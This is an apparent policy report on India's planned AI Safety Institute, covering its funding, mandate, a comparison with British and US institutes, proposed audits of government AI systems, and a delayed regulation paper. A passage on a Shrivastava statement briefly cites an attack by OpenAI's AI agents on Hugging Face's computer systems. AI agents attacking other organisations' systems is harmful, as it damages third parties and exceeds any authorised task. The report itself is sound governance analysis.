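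Vijay came to the Mission as chief executive of the authority that runs the Aadhaar identity scheme. An institute that reports to Vijay would be in an awkward position if it found faults in Aadhaar's face-matching software. That is another reason to let the institute's head publish results without the Mission's approval.

A staff count should show how many of the institute's full-time employees have run a test themselves, because a press release could easily present partner organisations' technical staff as the institute's own.

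### Money and computing power

MeitY gave Parliament a breakdown of the Mission's budget, which appears in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). The shares below are calculated from that breakdown.

| Part of the Mission | Crore rupees over five years | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
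| Innovation Centre, for Indian AI models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **10,371.92** | **100%** |

The Mission's plan allocates 223 rupees to computing for every rupee it allocates to safety. Even the allowance for overheads and contingency is five times the safety pillar's budget.

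The pillar has an average of about 4.1 crore rupees a year, which also has to support the 13 funded projects. If a qualified tester costs 30 lakh rupees (3 million) a year, including office space and equipment, a laboratory of 15 testers would cost 4.5 crore a year, more than the pillar's entire average annual budget.

Computing is a smaller problem. Renting a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips for a year would cost about 1.2 crore rupees at the lowest price bid in January 2025, or as little as 0.7 crore with the Mission's subsidy. The Mission also planned to have at least 10,000 chips of its own and could lend the institute time on them. A bias test on a bank's credit model needs hardly any computing, though testing advanced AI agents would take more than one server.

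The budget dates from March 2024, ten months before the government announced an institute, so it shows how little the government originally planned to spend on AI safety. The ministry described the pillar to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology as covering tools, guidelines and "self-assessment checklists for innovators", and did not mention a testing laboratory. The ministry may have moved money since the budget was set, so the institute's current spending could be higher.

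The shortage would be easy to fix. Moving 1% of the computing money to the safety pillar would more than triple the pillar's budget. The government has also found much larger sums for single centres, including 500 crore rupees for a Centre of Excellence in AI at IIT Madras, according to New India Samachar.

### Comparison with Britain and the United States

Britain's initial £100 million was about 54 times the five-year budget of India's safety pillar. The US Congress initially allowed up to $10 million for its institute in the 2024 financial year, roughly 83 crore rupees, or four times the Indian pillar's budget. Lower salaries in India narrow the gap but don't close it. If an Indian tester cost a quarter as much as a British one, the pillar's budget would still pay for less than a tenth of the work that Britain's first £100 million could.

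Britain also hired quickly. Research Professional News reported that in May 2024, about six months after the British institute opened, a House of Commons committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team and wanted the next government to let it keep recruiting. India announced its own institute almost two years ago.

The same British MPs expressed "major concern" that their institute could not get access to developers' future models. That concern still looks justified in 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly will not give the institute their new models. The American institute, CAISI, began with much less money but has better access, probably because the leading developers operate under American law. A larger budget would therefore help India hire testers but might not get them access to foreign companies' models.

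India's mandate is also the widest of the three. When the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. CAISI concentrates on dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The Indian institute is supposed to cover bias, security, content authentication and compliance in every industry.

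With so little money, the institute should first fund work that nobody abroad will do for it. Britain gives away its testing software and publishes findings about the cyber capabilities of new models, and India can use both. But no foreign institute is likely to find out whether a hiring tool marks down Dalit applicants.

### What the governance group has asked for

The AI Governance Group and the expert committee have both existed since April 2026, the group under the name AI Governance and Economic Group. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* traces the group's economic work partly to the government's Economic Survey, which recommended a coordinating authority to align AI deployment with labour market conditions.

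Searches found no task that the group has given the institute. The group appears to have the authority to assign one, because its terms of reference from MeitY include overseeing national initiatives on AI governance in the public and private sectors. The expert committee only advises the group, as Digital Watch's *India forms expert committee to support AI governance framework* explains, so a request for a test would more naturally come from the group.

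The group already needs test results to sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The order requires it to consider whether data, skills and laws are ready and whether workers can adjust, but does not list error rates. A hospital tool could qualify for "deploy" because hospitals have the scans, trained staff and legal permission to use it, even if nobody has measured how many cancers it misses. The group could fix this by requiring a test result before it puts any high-risk use in the "deploy" category.

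It will also need somebody to measure results. Aryan (2026) reports in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that officials expect the group to direct most funding to a few uses of AI in healthcare, agriculture and education, and to look for measurable outcomes within 12 to 18 months. If the departments that run these projects also measure them, the results will probably look better than they are. The institute could agree on the measures before each project starts and check the figures at the end.

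### A test the institute could run now

The quickest way to show that the institute works would be to test a system that an Indian government already owns, since no foreign developer would have to agree. A good candidate is Shiksha Setu, Assam's school attendance app, which the parliamentary report from the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology lists among India's AI successes. It has removed 400,000 "ghost students", names on school rolls that supposedly belong to no real pupil, and has saved the state money on school meals, uniforms and textbooks.

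If some of those names belonged to real children, the state may have saved money by denying them lunch. The report's entry on the app gives no error rate.

Testers could pick 1,000 of the removed names at random and send people to the schools and homes to look for the children. If they found 10, the estimated error rate would be 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the system would have wrongly removed around 4,000 children, and plausibly between 2,000 and 7,000. This would take careful fieldwork but almost no computing power. If Assam opened its records, let the institute publish the result, and put the wrongly removed children back on the rolls, the institute would have evidence for the last three checks in the table.

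Powergrid, the national transmission company, would be another useful subject. It uses AI to find broken conductors, damaged insulators and birds' nests in photographs of power lines, and the accuracy is 50–80%, depending on the type of defect. An accuracy of 50% might be tolerable for birds' nests but not for broken conductors. The institute could measure missed defects and false alarms separately for each type, using photographs that engineers have already checked.

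### The argument of late 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Hindustan Times published an essay arguing that India "must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute". According to the essay, if India waits, other countries will define AI safety for the developing world and India will inherit their definitions. Two weeks earlier, the newspaper's *The door is open* (2026) had urged India to use legislation to shape AI safety and set an example for other emerging economies.

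The warning about relying on foreign tests is persuasive for language and caste, which those tests cover poorly. It is less persuasive for cybersecurity. A model that can break into a British hospital's network can probably break into an Indian one, so India can learn most of what it needs to know from a British test.

The essay seems to contradict the official magazine, which had described a working institute six months earlier. Much of the disagreement is about the word "institute", which refers to a testing organisation in the essay and a research network in the magazine. India could easily have the network without the testing organisation.

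On 7 October, Shrivastava called for India to be included in international talks on AI safety. The presidents of the United States and China had met in Washington in late September and agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with another round due in November. Shrivastava wanted the two powers to consult India, "one of the leaders of Global South", and other countries before settling on rules, according to Business Standard.

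The argument for consulting India is that hundreds of millions of Indians will live with whatever the two powers agree, and this is true whether or not India has an institute. Shrivastava also spoke of a "dire need" for guardrails, citing Anthropic's Mythos model and an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Both examples involve very capable foreign models, which an institute that tests only Indian banks' and hospitals' applications would never examine.

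On 4 October, industry experts argued that India should write its own safety framework instead of copying the voluntary pact that President Trump and leading technology companies had signed on 29 September, Deccan Chronicle reported. They wanted a commitment that involved everyone affected and dealt with deepfakes and cyber-attacks, but disagreed about whether voluntary measures would be enough. An Indian framework would need somebody to check whether companies kept their promises, so this proposal strengthens the case for an institute.

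### The case for a small institute

Other people doubt that India needs to worry about the most advanced AI. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) said that India isn't at the forefront of AI development, so the spread of AI and its consequences are a more immediate concern. S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, wants safeguards that don't "stifle innovation", according to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). These views could support a small, advisory institute that concentrates on applications.

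**India mostly uses AI that others have built.** An Indian family is more likely to suffer from a bad welfare decision made with AI than from a rogue model in a laboratory, and Indian testers have the best chance of finding such errors. In 2024, Ikigai Law similarly wanted the institute to focus on India's domestic conditions. Advanced models built abroad can also harm India. Criminals can use one to attack an Indian bank, and an update to one can change thousands of Indian applications overnight. The institute therefore needs a few people who can test downloadable models and judge whether foreign findings apply in India.

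**Other governments already pay for expensive tests.** Repeating a British cyber evaluation at full cost would waste money that could pay for several bias tests. This is a good reason to specialise, but only if foreign institutes keep getting access to new models and publish what India needs, neither of which India controls.

**An adviser gets more cooperation than a regulator.** A hospital may be more willing to share its failures with a body that can't fine it. But the companies with the worst systems have the least reason to volunteer, so the Reserve Bank and government purchasers would still have to require them to cooperate.

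On balance, the case for starting with applications and advice is convincing. It doesn't justify having no known director or an average of 4.1 crore rupees a year for the entire pillar. Even an institute with only 20 testers, a small secure laboratory and agreements with two or three regulators could do useful work in its first year.

### The delayed consultation paper

On 8 October Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. He wanted it to focus on safety in the use of AI, including deepfakes, and also cover skills and the effects of AI on people. According to IANS, he said that legislation alone could not govern AI and that industry would have to take the main responsibility for dealing with its risks.

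On 23 October he said the government would ask citizens and industry for their views in the coming weeks, EconoTimes reported. Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam-language newspaper, also reported that the consultations would start within weeks. The one-month period ended on 8 November. On 6 December the Hindustan Times reported that the paper was late and that MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption.

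MeitY's explanation is reasonable up to a point, since a paper written around September's models could look out of date by December. But new models will keep arriving, so waiting for a quiet period could delay the paper indefinitely. The ministry could instead put lasting duties in the law, such as giving testers access and reporting serious failures, and leave technical limits to rules that officials can revise. Officials would need someone to test new models so they knew when to revise the limits, which is another reason to have an institute.

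The paper would not change the institute's powers by itself, because a consultation only gathers opinions. It is unknown whether the paper will propose new powers. Officials told Aryan in April that they expected a single legal framework for every AI company operating in India, with clear boundaries for products. Enforcing those boundaries would require testing products, but a law could assign the testing to private laboratories or sector regulators.

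When the paper appears, readers should check whether it gives the institute a right to demand access to AI systems and requires regulators to respond to its findings. A paper that only mentions the institute as a source of expertise would not strengthen its current position.

Even a strong proposal would take years to have an effect. Parliament passed the data protection act in August 2023, and the government took 27 months, until November 2025, to issue the rules that put it into operation. If Parliament passed an AI law at the end of 2027 and the rules took as long, the institute would get its powers in early 2030, after the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget had run out.

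Ministries can act sooner in some industries. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology records that in July 2020 the Ministry of Power ordered all imported power-system equipment to be tested in India for malware and other security flaws, in laboratories that the ministry designates. The ministry could extend the order to AI software that controls power lines and substations, and designate the institute as one of the laboratories. The institute would then have compulsory access to at least one class of AI systems without waiting for Parliament, provided it had the staff and a secure place to test them.
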